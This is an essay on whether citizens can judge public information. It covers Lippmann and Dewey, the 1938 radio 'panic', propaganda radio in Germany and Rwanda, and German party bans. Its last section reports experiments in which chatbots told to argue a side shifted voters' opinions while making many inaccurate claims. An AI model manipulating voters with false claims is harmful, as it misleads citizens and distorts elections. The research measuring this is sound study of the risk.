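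His remedy was to give officials better information. Each department of the federal government would have an intelligence bureau, with secure funding, tenure for its staff and access to the department's records. The experts would study and report but not decide. Lippmann thought they would be useful only if they did not care what was decided. But he also wrote that common interests "can be managed only by a specialized class", and readers have understandably remembered that phrase better than his limits on the experts' power.

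In *The Phantom Public*, Lippmann (1925) was gloomier about citizens and less impressed by experts. He compared the private citizen to a deaf spectator in the back row who cannot quite stay awake. He had met nobody, from presidents to professors of political science, who came close to the ideal citizen who understands every public question. He thought people were competent only at particular jobs, so an expert on railways was as much an outsider on farming as anyone else.

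He therefore argued that outsiders should not try to govern. When insiders cannot settle a question themselves, the public should step in and back one side. It can do this without understanding the details, by looking for simple signs, such as which side refuses an open inquiry or will not follow a settled rule. Otherwise, voters should support the party in power when things are going well and the opposition when they are going badly.

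Lippmann's argument is hard to dismiss because it depends on citizens' circumstances, not their intelligence. Its weak point is the public's role as umpire. If insiders can manufacture consent, they can also manufacture the signs by which the public judges them, including an inquiry that only looks open. The public also needs to know when to step in, and for that it depends on an unreliable press.

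None of this requires taking away anyone's vote. Congress later created bodies much like Lippmann's bureaus, including the Council of Economic Advisers in 1946 and the Congressional Budget Office in 1974. They advise politicians whom voters can remove. The Budget Office also publishes its forecasts, so the public can use them too.

### Dewey's reply

The philosopher John Dewey reviewed *Public Opinion* in 1922 and called it "perhaps the most effective indictment of democracy as currently conceived ever penned". He admired its diagnosis and accepted most of it in his fullest answer, *The Public and Its Problems* (1927).

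Dewey defined a public as the people affected by others' dealings so seriously that someone has to look after their interests. A deal that affects only the two people who make it is private. Railways, large companies and world war had spread the effects of private decisions across whole continents, and the people affected no longer knew who else was affected or what the cause was. Dewey thought the public was confused because industry had changed faster than the public's means of finding out what was happening to it. He believed people could repair this fault, and he did not think it proved that citizens were unfit.

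Dewey also explained why experts need the public. "The man who wears the shoe knows best that it pinches," he wrote, even though the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. Experts who never hear from the public will solve the wrong problem, and in time they will become a class with private interests. He thought voting matters partly because it forces a discussion that brings people's troubles to light. So he wanted better conditions for debate and social scientists who published their findings in a form ordinary people could use.

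His reply is weakest on how to do this. He put his hope in local communities where people talk face to face, but had just explained that the forces affecting them operated on a far larger scale. He described no institution as definite as Lippmann's bureaus. Still, this weakness does not defeat the shoe argument, because that argument applies even if the experts are honest and right about the facts.

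The sociologist Michael Schudson argued in 2008 that the "Lippmann–Dewey debate", which textbooks often present with Lippmann as the enemy of democracy and Dewey as its champion, is largely an invention of the 1980s and 1990s. In his reading, Lippmann wanted experts to inform elected representatives, not to replace the public. Dewey's own words support Schudson. In a note to *The Public and Its Problems*, Dewey acknowledged his debt to Lippmann for ideas throughout the discussion, even where the two reached different conclusions. Lippmann never published a reply. They disagreed mainly about whether better education and communication could make citizens much more capable.

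### The Martians and the panic

Neither man had much evidence about how ordinary people react to false information. CBS radio's broadcast of Orson Welles's adaptation of *The War of the Worlds* on 30 October 1938 seemed to provide it. Much of the play took the form of news bulletins about Martians landing in New Jersey. The next day's front pages, which the media scholar W. Joseph Campbell has collected, included the headline "Radio Fake Scares Nation".

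The Princeton psychologist Hadley Cantril gave the story scientific backing in *The Invasion from Mars* (1940), though his figures rest on a chain of estimates. He put the audience at six million, a compromise between a ratings company's four million and an opinion poll's twelve million. About 28% of listeners in that poll said they had taken the play for news, and about 70% of those said it had frightened or disturbed them. Applied to six million listeners, these percentages give about 1.2 million frightened people.

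Each step in this reasoning is weak. The pollsters asked their questions six weeks after the broadcast, when people had read a great deal about the panic and may have falsely remembered listening. "Frightened or disturbed" could mean anything from a moment's unease to running into the street. To explain the panic, Cantril's team interviewed 135 people in New Jersey, but they chose most of them because the broadcast had upset them, so the interviews could not show how common that reaction was. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *From Mercury to Mars* (2013) points out that Cantril himself could call only a small percentage of responses panic.

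Others then dropped his qualifications. Time's *Radio*, reviewing the book, claimed that most of the 1.2 million frightened listeners "ran for the exits", watched the road for Martians or otherwise behaved oddly. A publisher's summary still in use repeats that at least a million people were frightened.

A better measurement came from the ratings company C. E. Hooper, which happened to be telephoning 5,000 households on the night of the broadcast to ask what they were listening to. Only about 2% named the Welles play or anything like it, and nobody said they were listening to a news broadcast. Most radio listeners had tuned in to a popular comedy show on another network. The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow used this survey in a 2013 *Slate* article, which Socolow discussed with WNYC Studios, and concluded that there was "no widespread freak-out". Socolow reports in *The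 Hyped Panic Over 'War of the Worlds'* that CBS also ran a survey that night, but scholars cannot see the data.

Some people were certainly frightened. Telephone traffic in northern New Jersey rose by more than a third during the hour, although many of the callers were sensibly checking the story. Some of those who believed it thought that Germany was attacking, which was wrong but not absurd, since Europe had nearly gone to war over Czechoslovakia a month earlier.

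Several groups had reasons to accept the larger story. Radio was taking advertising from newspapers, whose editors were glad to portray it as dangerous. Researchers needed money to study the new medium, and the Rockefeller Archive Center describes how the broadcast fascinated the foundation staff who could provide it. Many readers probably also readily believed that other people were more gullible than they were, a tendency psychologists now call the third-person effect.

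The government responded mildly, considering what officials thought had happened. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulated radio, looked into the broadcast but did not punish CBS, which promised not to use fake news bulletins in plays again. This remedy would have been reasonable even if the panic had been as large as the papers claimed.

Paul Lazarsfeld, who had helped CBS design its survey on the night of the broadcast, later studied voters with much better methods. During the 1940 presidential campaign, his team interviewed 600 people in Erie County, Ohio, month after month. Only about 8% switched from one party's candidate to the other's, and many people took their political views from friends and family more than from radio or newspapers. A study of one county in one election cannot settle the question for other media, but these voters did not look like people who would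 believe whatever they heard.

### Too many participants

In 1975, the year Congress made its ban on literacy tests permanent, the Trilateral Commission published a warning about too much participation. The commission, founded two years earlier, brought together prominent private citizens from Western Europe, North America and Japan. The French sociologist Michel Crozier, the American political scientist Samuel Huntington and the Japanese sociologist Joji Watanuki wrote the warning as a task force.

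Crozier, Huntington and Watanuki (1975) opened *The Crisis of Democracy* with a forecast attributed to the West German chancellor Willy Brandt, that Western Europe had "only 20 or 30 more years of democracy left". They called democracy viable, but they thought its troubles came partly from its own workings, and they named Lippmann among the writers who had made the same point earlier. Citizens were asking governments for more while trusting them less.

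They had reasons to worry. Inflation was high, the United States had failed in Vietnam, and Richard Nixon had resigned in 1974 over the Watergate scandal. Crozier wrote that Europe's political systems were "overloaded with participants and demands". He argued that governments had once coped by keeping the public at a distance and filtering who could reach them, but that the "information explosion" had made this distance hard to maintain. He therefore treated the public's unruliness and the new media as parts of the same problem.

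Crozier's main example works against his argument. He compared the decision in the 1890s to build the first Paris metro line with the decision in the 1960s to build the city's regional express railway. The first was slow and followed a lively public debate, and he judged it financially and socially sound. Officials made the second in "semisecret", after heavy lobbying and fighting between departments, and the results were much poorer. Crozier blamed complexity and centralisation, but the example gives no reason to think that fewer participants would have helped.

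Huntington wrote the chapter on the United States. He believed that the president's power had declined there while the national media's had grown, and he dated much of the change to 1963, when the television networks lengthened their evening news to half an hour. He cited surveys in which people who relied on television for news were more cynical and less attached to a party, even after allowing for education and income. In a poll he also cited, 490 prominent Americans rated institutions for their influence on national decisions, and television came first with 7.2 out of 10, ahead of the White House with 6.9.

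This evidence is thin. The poll measured what prominent people believed about television, and the Martian story is a reason to be cautious about such beliefs. The surveys cannot show whether television made people cynical or whether people who already disliked politics skipped newspapers. In *A Virtuous Circle* (2000), the political scientist Pippa Norris found in data from Europe and the United States that people who followed the news more closely, on television as well as in print, tended to know more, trust more and take part more.

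Huntington also treated the media's victories over Nixon as a sign of trouble. Journalists had published the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War that showed governments had misled the public, and they had helped expose Watergate. Huntington wrote that journalists had helped force out a president elected by one of the largest majorities in American history. But Nixon had covered up a crime, and voters had not known that when they elected him.

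Huntington blamed some of America's problems on an "excess of democracy" and wanted more moderation in two senses. First, he thought voting was not the right way to decide everything, and that in a university or an army, expertise or rank may matter more. Second, he thought a democracy usually needs "some measure of apathy and noninvolvement" from some people. He observed that every past democracy had contained marginal groups that took little part, which was undemocratic but had helped the system to work. Because Black Americans were now becoming full participants, he asked every group to show more restraint.

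He did not propose excluding anyone from politics again. But he credited apathy with keeping American democracy stable, and what looked like apathy among Black people in Louisiana had been the result of registrars keeping them off the rolls. Asking everyone to hold back also burdens people unequally, since those who already have what they want lose least by making no demands.

An appendix set out proposals for the Commission to discuss. Some were uncontroversial, such as stronger political parties and better economic planning. On the media, the appendix supported the right to publish without prior censorship, but it also proposed that governments be able to withhold information at the source and that courts make it easier for officials to sue for libel. It called for journalists to set up press councils to enforce standards. If they did not, "regulation by the government" could follow. On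 universities, it suggested that countries either lower graduates' expectations about jobs or redesign courses around the economy's needs. Some of these proposals would limit speech and information, but none would restrict the right to vote.

Members of the Commission debated the study in Kyoto on 31 May 1975, and some of them thought it far too gloomy. The sharpest response came from Ralf Dahrendorf, a German-born sociologist who directed the London School of Economics. He warned against believing that the world would be easier to govern with a little more unemployment, a little less education and "a little less freedom of expression". Huntington's Harvard colleague Sidney Verba had already objected to an earlier passage, in which Huntington called hierarchy, secrecy and deception unavoidable in government. Huntington printed a footnote with Verba's comment that distrust of authority and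 "yelling from the back of the room at city council meetings" are unavoidable in democratic government too.

### How the forecast fared

Critics such as the linguist Noam Chomsky have cited the study ever since as proof that the powerful fear popular participation. The forecast has received less attention. Brandt's thirty years ended in 2004, and no country in Western Europe had become a dictatorship, nor had Japan or the United States. Inflation fell in the 1980s. Huntington had noted that no recent American president had served two full terms, but four of those elected between 1980 and 2008 did.

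*The Crisis of Democracy* was partly right. In 1974 a little over a third of Americans said they trusted the federal government to do the right thing most of the time, and in most polls since 2010 the figure has been closer to a fifth. Governments still struggled to satisfy everyone who made demands on them. But distrust did not make the countries it studied ungovernable in the period its warning covered, and their governments survived without the restraints on the press that its appendix proposed.

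Voting trends at the time also fit the overload theory poorly. Americans joined more protests and campaigns in the 1960s, but turnout in presidential elections fell from about 63% of eligible voters in 1960 to about 55% in 1976. If the main danger had been too much participation, the decline in voting should have eased it.

The authors and the Commission's director, Zbigniew Brzezinski, had first met in Palo Alto, California, on 20 and 21 April 1974 to outline the study. Four days later, army officers in Portugal overthrew the oldest dictatorship in Western Europe. Greece's military government fell that July, and Spain held free elections in 1977. In 1991 Huntington published *The Third Wave*, which counted about thirty countries that had become democracies since 1974, beginning with Portugal.

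## Radio in Germany and Rwanda, and the doctrine of militant democracy

Few Americans panicked over the 1938 "War of the Worlds" broadcast. But radio helped entrench a dictatorship in Germany in the same decade, and it helped start killings in Rwanda in 1994. These cases are the strongest historical evidence that a medium can help destroy a democracy or a people. They are hard to use as an argument for giving governments more power over the media, because in both countries the government, or people close to it, controlled the station.

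In 1937 the lawyer Karl Loewenstein, who had left Germany when the Nazis took power, argued for militant democracy, which denies political rights to democracy's enemies. West Germany later wrote a version of this doctrine into its constitution, and German politicians are now arguing about whether to use it against the second-largest party in parliament.

### German radio before and after January 1933

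The Nazi party won 2.6% of the vote in 1928, 18.3% in September 1930 and 37.3% in July 1932, and it made most of these gains without radio. The Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy from 1918 to 1933, kept broadcasting under public supervision. From 1929 the stations carried political news that favoured the government, and until the summer of 1932 they gave the Nazis almost no airtime.

Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) measured the effect of radio in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* by comparing places with strong and weak signals. They predicted signal strength across the country and used local subscription records to check that a stronger signal meant more listeners. While the news favoured the republic, the Nazi vote grew more slowly in places with access to radio. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the stations switched to his side, and the effect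 reversed in the campaign for the 5 March election. Radio then helped the party recruit members and encouraged ordinary people to denounce Jews to the authorities.

Anti-Semitic broadcasts led to more denunciations where anti-Semitism had long been strong but backfired where it had long been weak.

This method compares places, so it misses anything that changed opinion everywhere at once. At the start of 1933, only about one German household in four had a licensed set. The Nazis also used police powers in the March election campaign, arresting thousands of Communists and closing opposition newspapers, so listeners heard almost nothing to counter the propaganda. Even then, the party won only 43.9% of the vote. Radio helped Hitler stay in power, but it did not bring him to power.

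In 1932 the conservative chancellor Franz von Papen removed the radio stations' private shareholders and put broadcasting under firmer central control, partly to give his government a stronger voice. Hitler inherited this system within months, so he did not have to seize the network.

### Hate radio in Rwanda

Between April and July 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority organised the killing of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), which had opened the year before, called Tutsis cockroaches, urged listeners to exterminate them and sometimes broadcast where particular people could be found.

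Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used Rwanda's hills to estimate how many people RTLM drew into the killing. Hills block radio signals, so one village might hear the station and a similar one nearby might not, for reasons unrelated to how its people felt about Tutsis. He compared the calculated reception in each village with the number of people later prosecuted for violence there. A one-standard-deviation rise in coverage, a typical difference between villages, was associated with a 12–13% rise in participation. Reception of another station, which did not call for killing, made no difference.

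Rwandan courts prosecuted about 77,000 people for organised violence, mostly in militias, and 432,000 for less organised attacks. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes the participation of about 51,000 of these 509,000 people, or 10%, to the radio station RTLM. He estimates that about 6,000 people joined militia violence because their own village could receive RTLM, and another 16,000 because neighbouring villages could. This pattern suggests that the broadcasts won over a few local leaders, who then recruited others.

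Other researchers doubt the 10% estimate. Danning wrote *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (2018) while working for an American free-speech group. He objects that reception in a village is a poor guide to how much its people listened. The 1991 census found radios in 34% of households, while the reception data put only about 20% of the population within range. Many Rwandans farmed on hillsides, where signals are better than in the valleys, and they may have carried radios to work, as people did in Zambia and Kenya.

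Danning also took radio reception out of the statistical model and found that the model predicted just as well without it. Given two random villages, it picked the one with more perpetrators 64.4% of the time with the reception data and 64.5% of the time without.

Neither objection refutes the estimate. Random errors in measuring listening would usually make the effect look smaller than it was, and a factor that caused a tenth of participation may add little to a forecast. But the errors may not have been random, and the whole estimate depends on this one measure.

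In 2002 the political scientist Scott Straus surveyed 210 perpetrators of the Rwandan genocide who had confessed and been sentenced, choosing them at random in 15 prisons. His *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* reports that about 85% of those who answered the question said radio had not led them to take part, and nobody named it as the main reason. Most had joined after someone approached them in person, usually an official, a local leader or a group of violent men. Prisoners may lie, but those who wanted to shift the blame had good reason to mention the radio.

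Straus also found that the timing of the broadcasts did not match the timing of the killing well. Most of the killing happened in April, while most of the surviving recordings of extreme broadcasts date from mid-May or later. He still thinks radio had a real but marginal effect, because it helped hardliners coordinate and showed everyone else who was in charge.

The newest study, *How Radio Affects Violent Conflict* (Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton, 2024), reaches a similar conclusion. It used more accurate measures of coverage and participation, and found no significant link between RTLM and the number of people who took part. But killing was more likely to begin immediately in areas that could receive the station. The study suggests that the broadcasts helped bring together enough people to start it. The figure of 51,000 is therefore doubtful, but there is good evidence that RTLM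 helped a smaller number of violent people begin the killing.

Silencing such a station would have met even the strictest test for limiting speech, but Rwanda's government was never likely to do it. RTLM was private in name, but its founders belonged to the extremist Hutu Power movement, and President Juvénal Habyarimana was one of the station's strongest backers. One founder, Ferdinand Nahimana, had run the agency that regulated the media. The information minister, Faustin Rucogoza, came from an opposition party in the coalition and twice summoned the station's managers to tell them to stop inciting hatred. Soldiers murdered him on 7 April 1994, the first day of the genocide, and RTLM became the voice of the new government.

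Outsiders could have acted without this conflict of interest. That May, American officials considered jamming RTLM from an aircraft but rejected the idea, partly because of the cost.

### Printed manuals for witch-hunters

European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft between 1450 and 1750 and executed about half of them, though Europeans had believed in witches for centuries without hunting them on this scale. Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Hsiao (2024), in *Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe*, argue that the hunts grew out of a new idea that spread from city to city. Printed treatises presented witchcraft as a conspiracy with the devil and contained instructions for judges on prosecuting it. Cities began persecuting witches after these treatises were published, and trials in nearby cities spread the practice.

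Print cannot be the whole explanation. The best-known manual, the *Malleus Maleficarum*, first appeared in the 1480s, but the worst persecutions came between about 1560 and 1630. Leeson and Russ (2017), in *Witch Trials*, use records of more than 43,000 accused people in 21 countries to argue that the Catholic and Protestant churches competed for followers by showing their zeal against witches. They found more trials where the two churches contested the same territory. Both explanations could be true, since judges could have learned how to hold trials from manuals and been motivated to hold them by competition between the churches.

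In either account, the dangerous readers were clergymen and magistrates, the kind of people Parliament chose as licensers in England. The *Malleus* came with a papal decree against witchcraft and what its author presented as the approval of Cologne's theologians. Church censors would probably have let it through.

### Mobile internet and confidence in government

Mobile internet is much harder for a government to control than a radio station. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2020), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, studied the spread of third-generation (3G) phone networks, the first that let people browse the web freely and watch video on their phones. They used coverage data and Gallup interviews with 840,537 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017 to track how opinion changed in each region as the network arrived. In an average region, 39% of the population gained access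 over the decade, which lowered confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51%.

Regions that got 3G early may differ in other ways, so Guriev and colleagues checked the result using lightning. Frequent strikes make phone networks more expensive to run, so 3G spread more slowly in stormy regions for reasons unrelated to politics. This comparison confirmed the fall in confidence in government. Confidence in the local police, whom people can judge without the internet, did not change.

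Governments seem to have deserved much of the confidence they lost. Confidence fell only where governments did not censor the internet, and corrupt governments that did censor it kept their approval because their citizens knew less. Real corruption scandals raised perceived corruption more in regions with 3G, while in the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, 3G raised approval of the government.

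The results for European elections are less reassuring. The arrival of 3G reduced governing parties' vote share by 4.7 points over the decade in an average region. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing. If voters had simply learned that their government was corrupt, those other parties should have gained too. Guriev and colleagues had no data to test whether false stories explain the difference, though they describe how Jair Bolsonaro's campaign spread falsehoods on WhatsApp before Brazil's 2018 election. Someone who fears information chaos can fairly cite this difference. But confidence fell by 2.5 points, and some of that fall was well founded, so it is far from enough to show that the public cannot judge its government.

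The same data also show why a government's popularity is a bad measure of whether its information policy works. Censorship protects the popularity of the officials who would decide whether to use it.

When West Germany rebuilt broadcasting after 1945, it kept radio under public control, with safeguards against the government of the day. Under pressure from the occupying powers, it gave radio to regional public corporations supervised by councils drawn from churches, unions, parties and other groups. In 1961 the Federal Constitutional Court stopped Chancellor Konrad Adenauer from setting up a television company under federal control.

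### Loewenstein's argument

Loewenstein, a Jewish lawyer who had taught at the University of Munich, moved to the United States in 1933. He set out the doctrine in "Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights", published in two parts in the *American Political Science Review* in 1937.

Loewenstein thought fascism was less a set of beliefs than a technique for winning power. It had no consistent programme for opponents to refute. It relied on marches, uniforms, nationalist excitement and the threat of violence, and used radio and other modern technology to spread the excitement. He believed a democratic government could not reply in kind because it has to give people reasons. John Milton had expected truth to defeat falsehood in a free and open encounter, but Loewenstein thought the fascists were not taking part in the argument at all.

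The Nazis used free speech, free assembly and seats in parliament to take power legally, and then abolished all three. Loewenstein called democracy's own procedures "the Trojan horse by which the enemy enters the city".

Several European democracies had already begun to defend themselves, and he wanted others to copy them. He listed more than a dozen types of law, including bans on subversive parties, private armies and political uniforms. Other laws limited public meetings, punished incitement against sections of the population, removed disloyal officials and set up political police to watch extremists. He wrote that democracies should do this "even at the risk and cost of violating fundamental principles".

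Militant democracy differs from the older arguments for restriction because it targets movements for their aims and does not require citizens to prove their competence. But Loewenstein's view of propaganda owes much to the crowd theory that Gustave Le Bon had popularised, and the results from German radio contradict part of that view. Sober pro-government news slowed the growth of the Nazi vote. A defender of Loewenstein can answer that the news had this effect on stations that kept the Nazis off the air, and the evidence cannot separate the effect of the news from the effect of the exclusion.

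The evidence from two small countries is also mixed. In April 1937 Léon Degrelle, the leader of Belgium's fascist Rexist party, forced a by-election in Brussels. The main parties united behind the prime minister, who won about 76% of the vote to Degrelle's 19%, and the Rexists never recovered. In Estonia, Konstantin Päts, the head of government, declared a state of emergency in March 1934 to stop a far-right movement that looked likely to win the coming elections. He arrested its leaders, called off the elections and ruled as an autocrat, and the emergency lasted until the Soviet occupation of 1940.

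### Whether Weimar was too tolerant

Free-speech advocates such as Jacob Mchangama dispute the history behind the doctrine, because Weimar Germany restricted the Nazis many times. After nationalists murdered the foreign minister, Walther Rathenau, in 1922, parliament passed a Law for the Protection of the Republic that let governments ban associations, meetings and newspapers. The Nazi party was illegal for more than a year after Hitler's failed coup in Munich in November 1923. Several states then banned Hitler from speaking in public. The bans lasted until 1927 in Bavaria and 1928 in Prussia, the two largest states. The police repeatedly closed Nazi papers, including Joseph Goebbels's *Der Angriff* in Berlin.

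The party used these bans for publicity. A 1926 poster showed Hitler with his mouth taped shut, with the complaint that he alone, out of 2 billion people on earth, was not allowed to speak in Germany.

The Nazis were still a tiny party when the last speaking bans ended, and they grew after that, so the bans may have worked. But the economy was also doing well during the bans, and the party's surge came with the Depression. The timing therefore can't show whether the bans or the economy kept the party small.

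A better reply from defenders of militant democracy is that officials enforced the laws unevenly. The statistician Emil Julius Gumbel counted 354 political murders by the far right between 1919 and 1922, of which 326 went unpunished, and 22 by the far left, of which 4 went unpunished. The judges who convicted Hitler of treason in 1924 gave him five years, the shortest sentence the law allowed, and he left prison that December. The 1922 law required courts to expel foreigners convicted of such crimes. Hitler was an Austrian citizen, but the judges refused to expel him because they considered him German in thought and feeling. In April 1932 the government banned the SA, the Nazi Party's private army. Papen lifted the ban two months later so that Hitler would tolerate his new government.

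This reply shows that Weimar never tested a firm and impartial ban. It also exposes a weakness in the doctrine, since many judges and ministers may sympathise with an extremist movement, or want a deal with it, just when a democracy most needs them to act against it.

Such powers can also pass to a new government. Weimar governments had often used emergency decrees under Article 48 of the constitution, and in February 1933 Hitler's government used the same article to shut opposition newspapers and imprison its opponents without trial. The decree issued after the Reichstag fire that month stayed in force until 1945.

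### Party bans under the Basic Law

West Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, deals with this weakness by taking the decision away from ministers. Under Article 21, a party is unconstitutional if its aims, or the behaviour of its supporters, show that it seeks to undermine or abolish the "free democratic basic order" or endangers the existence of the state. The government or either house of parliament can apply for a ban, but only the Federal Constitutional Court can impose one, and two-thirds of the judges on the panel must agree.

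| Year | Party | Recent vote share | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 | Socialist Reich Party, made up largely of former Nazis | 11% in Lower Saxony, 1951 | Ban and loss of seats |
| 1956 | Communist Party of Germany | 2.2% nationally, 1953 | Ban |
| 2003 | National Democratic Party (NPD), far right | 0.4% nationally, 2002 | Case dropped because the state had informers in the party's leadership |
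| 2017 | NPD | 1.3% nationally, 2013 | Unconstitutional aims, but no ban |
| 2024 | Die Heimat, the renamed NPD | 0.1% nationally, 2021 | No public funding for six years |

The ban on the Communists had the weakest justification and probably did the most harm. The court took almost five years to decide the case, and by then the party had lost all its seats in the national parliament. The judges held that a party could be unconstitutional even if it had no prospect of achieving its aims in the foreseeable future. By a common estimate, prosecutors investigated more than 100,000 people for Communist activity between 1951 and 1968, and courts convicted several thousand.

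In 2017 the court declined to ban the NPD. It found that the party wanted to replace democracy with an ethnically defined state and that its ideas resembled those of the Nazis. But the court now required specific and weighty evidence that a party might succeed, and the NPD had about 6,000 members and no seat in any state parliament. This brought German law closer to the rule in human rights law that a government must show that a threat is as large as it claims.

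Parliament responded that summer by amending Article 21 to allow a milder measure. The court can now take public money and tax advantages away from a party with unconstitutional aims, however small it is. The court did this to Die Heimat in 2024, and the party can still stand in elections.

Under the 2017 rule, the court cannot ban a party while it is small, and once the party is large enough to ban, a ban would strip millions of voters of their representatives. Supporters argue that a ban is still safer than waiting until the party controls the police and appoints the judges.

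### The current disputes

Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party founded in 2013, won 20.8% of the vote in the national election of February 2025. It would easily meet the requirement of having some prospect of success, so a case for banning it would depend on its aims. In May 2025 the domestic intelligence agency classified the whole party as confirmed right-wing extremist, then suspended the label days later after the party sued. In February 2026 an administrative court in Cologne ordered the agency not to use the label for the time being. The judges saw strong grounds to suspect unconstitutional aims within the party, but not enough evidence that these aims defined the party as a whole.

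The Social Democrats voted in June 2025 to prepare an application to ban the AfD, while many in the Christian Democrats, who lead the government, remain doubtful. Both parties compete with the AfD for votes and would gain from a ban. Under the Basic Law, rivals may bring the case but cannot decide it.

That separation has worked against ministers at least once. In July 2024 the interior minister, Nancy Faeser, banned the far-right magazine *Compact* by treating its publisher as an extremist association. Within a month the Federal Administrative Court let the magazine resume publication, and in June 2025 it struck down the ban because the unconstitutional material did not dominate the magazine enough to justify closing it.

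Local elections have weaker safeguards. In August 2025, five months after Romania barred the presidential candidate Călin Georgescu, the election committee in the German city of Ludwigshafen kept the AfD's Joachim Paul off the ballot for mayor. The committee, which included members of rival parties, excluded him because it doubted his loyalty to the constitution. The courts declined to step in before the vote and told Paul he could challenge the result afterwards.

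A ban on the AfD would affect a much larger party than the ban on the Socialist Reich Party did. The Socialist Reich Party had 16 seats in the parliament of Lower Saxony after the 1951 election, while the AfD won 152 seats in the national parliament in 2025.

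## How far AI changes voters' opinions

Researchers can measure AI's effect on voters more directly than historians can measure radio's effect on German voters, which they have to infer from old maps of signal strength. They can randomly assign people to talk to a chatbot and then ask everyone the same questions. A chatbot instructed to change someone's mind on a political question often succeeds, at least for a while. But few people have that conversation unless a researcher pays them to. Anyone who claims that AI can steer an electorate has to account for both findings.

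### What one conversation can do

The largest experiments appear in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). In three experiments with a combined sample of 76,977, adults in Britain discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models. The researchers told the model which side to argue. Before and after the chat, each person rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. The effect is the difference in agreement, in percentage points, between these people and a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

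The average effect was 9.4 points overall and 15.2 points among people who had disagreed with the statement beforehand. The researchers then varied one thing at a time to see what made a model more persuasive.

| Change | Points added to the effect |
|---|---|
| A newer version of the model GPT-4o, of about the same size, with different final training | 3.5 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.9 |
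| Choosing, at each turn, the reply that a second model predicts will persuade most (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| Tailoring the argument to the individual | 0.4 |

The last row is evidence against the popular fear that AI will win votes by matching its message to each voter's personality. The method in the third row is more worrying. With it, a small open model, of a kind that can run on a laptop, persuaded people at least as well as the older GPT-4o. A government could not prevent that by regulating a few large companies.

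The models persuaded people mainly by giving them facts. Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion, while storytelling and moral appeals had less effect. But accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. Across all the experiments, 81% of the claims were accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a model with every advantage at once would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.1 points if they started out opposed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

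The models' persuasiveness did not come from false claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, who helped lead the research, suspects that a model pushed to produce more and more facts runs out of true ones and starts producing false ones.

The participants responded to evidence, which fits badly with Gustave Le Bon's picture of a public that responds to assertion and repetition. The results fit Walter Lippmann's picture better, because even sensible people cannot check claims as fast as the chatbot made them. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims in a conversation, and the average chat lasted nine minutes.

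### Candidates in three countries

Most people have firmer views about presidential candidates than about policy details, but chatbots can shift those views too. For a study published in *Nature*, Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues paired 2,306 Americans with a chatbot two months before the 2024 US election. The chatbot argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, chosen at random. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. The larger shift was about four times the effect of ads that researchers had tested in 2016 and 2020.

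In repeat experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points, a much larger effect than in the United States. In AFP's *Studies* (2025), Rand said that roughly one participant in ten in those countries switched their stated vote, compared with about one in 25 in the United States. About a third of the US effect remained a month later. In the British experiments on policy issues, between 36% and 42% remained.

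Americans had been hearing about Trump for nine years by then, which may explain why their opinions shifted less. The largest shift came among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. People who knew less about politics were also easier to persuade. AI persuasion is therefore likely to matter more in a referendum on an unfamiliar question or a race between unknown candidates, where ordinary campaigning also works best, than in a presidential election.

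In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, although the researchers had instructed them to be truthful. Rand thinks the models were reproducing a pattern in the online text they were trained on. If he is right, a campaign using chatbots could spread falsehoods without intending to.

Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) cautions that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and that real campaigns may produce different results. The researchers also paid the participants to take part, whereas a real campaign has to find people willing to listen.

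### What it costs to get people to chat

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with videos made by human campaigners in two experiments with about 10,400 people. The chatbots and videos were about equally persuasive. Both raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents by about 13 points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher five weeks later.

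The researchers then bought ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations. When they offered a dollar for taking part, 8,253 people saw the ad and 73 of them (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. The researchers put the cost of a conversation with a member of Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, at $2.39. If every conversation has the 5-point effect, AI costs $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, compared with their figure of $100 for YouTube ads that viewers cannot skip.

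This comparison favours AI because of two assumptions, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They assumed that a chat works as well in real life as in a survey if people agree to chat. For the advertisements, they asked 12 experts how much of the survey effect would survive in real life and used the lowest answer, 1%, rather than the median, 14%. At 14%, an advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, much less than the chatbot.

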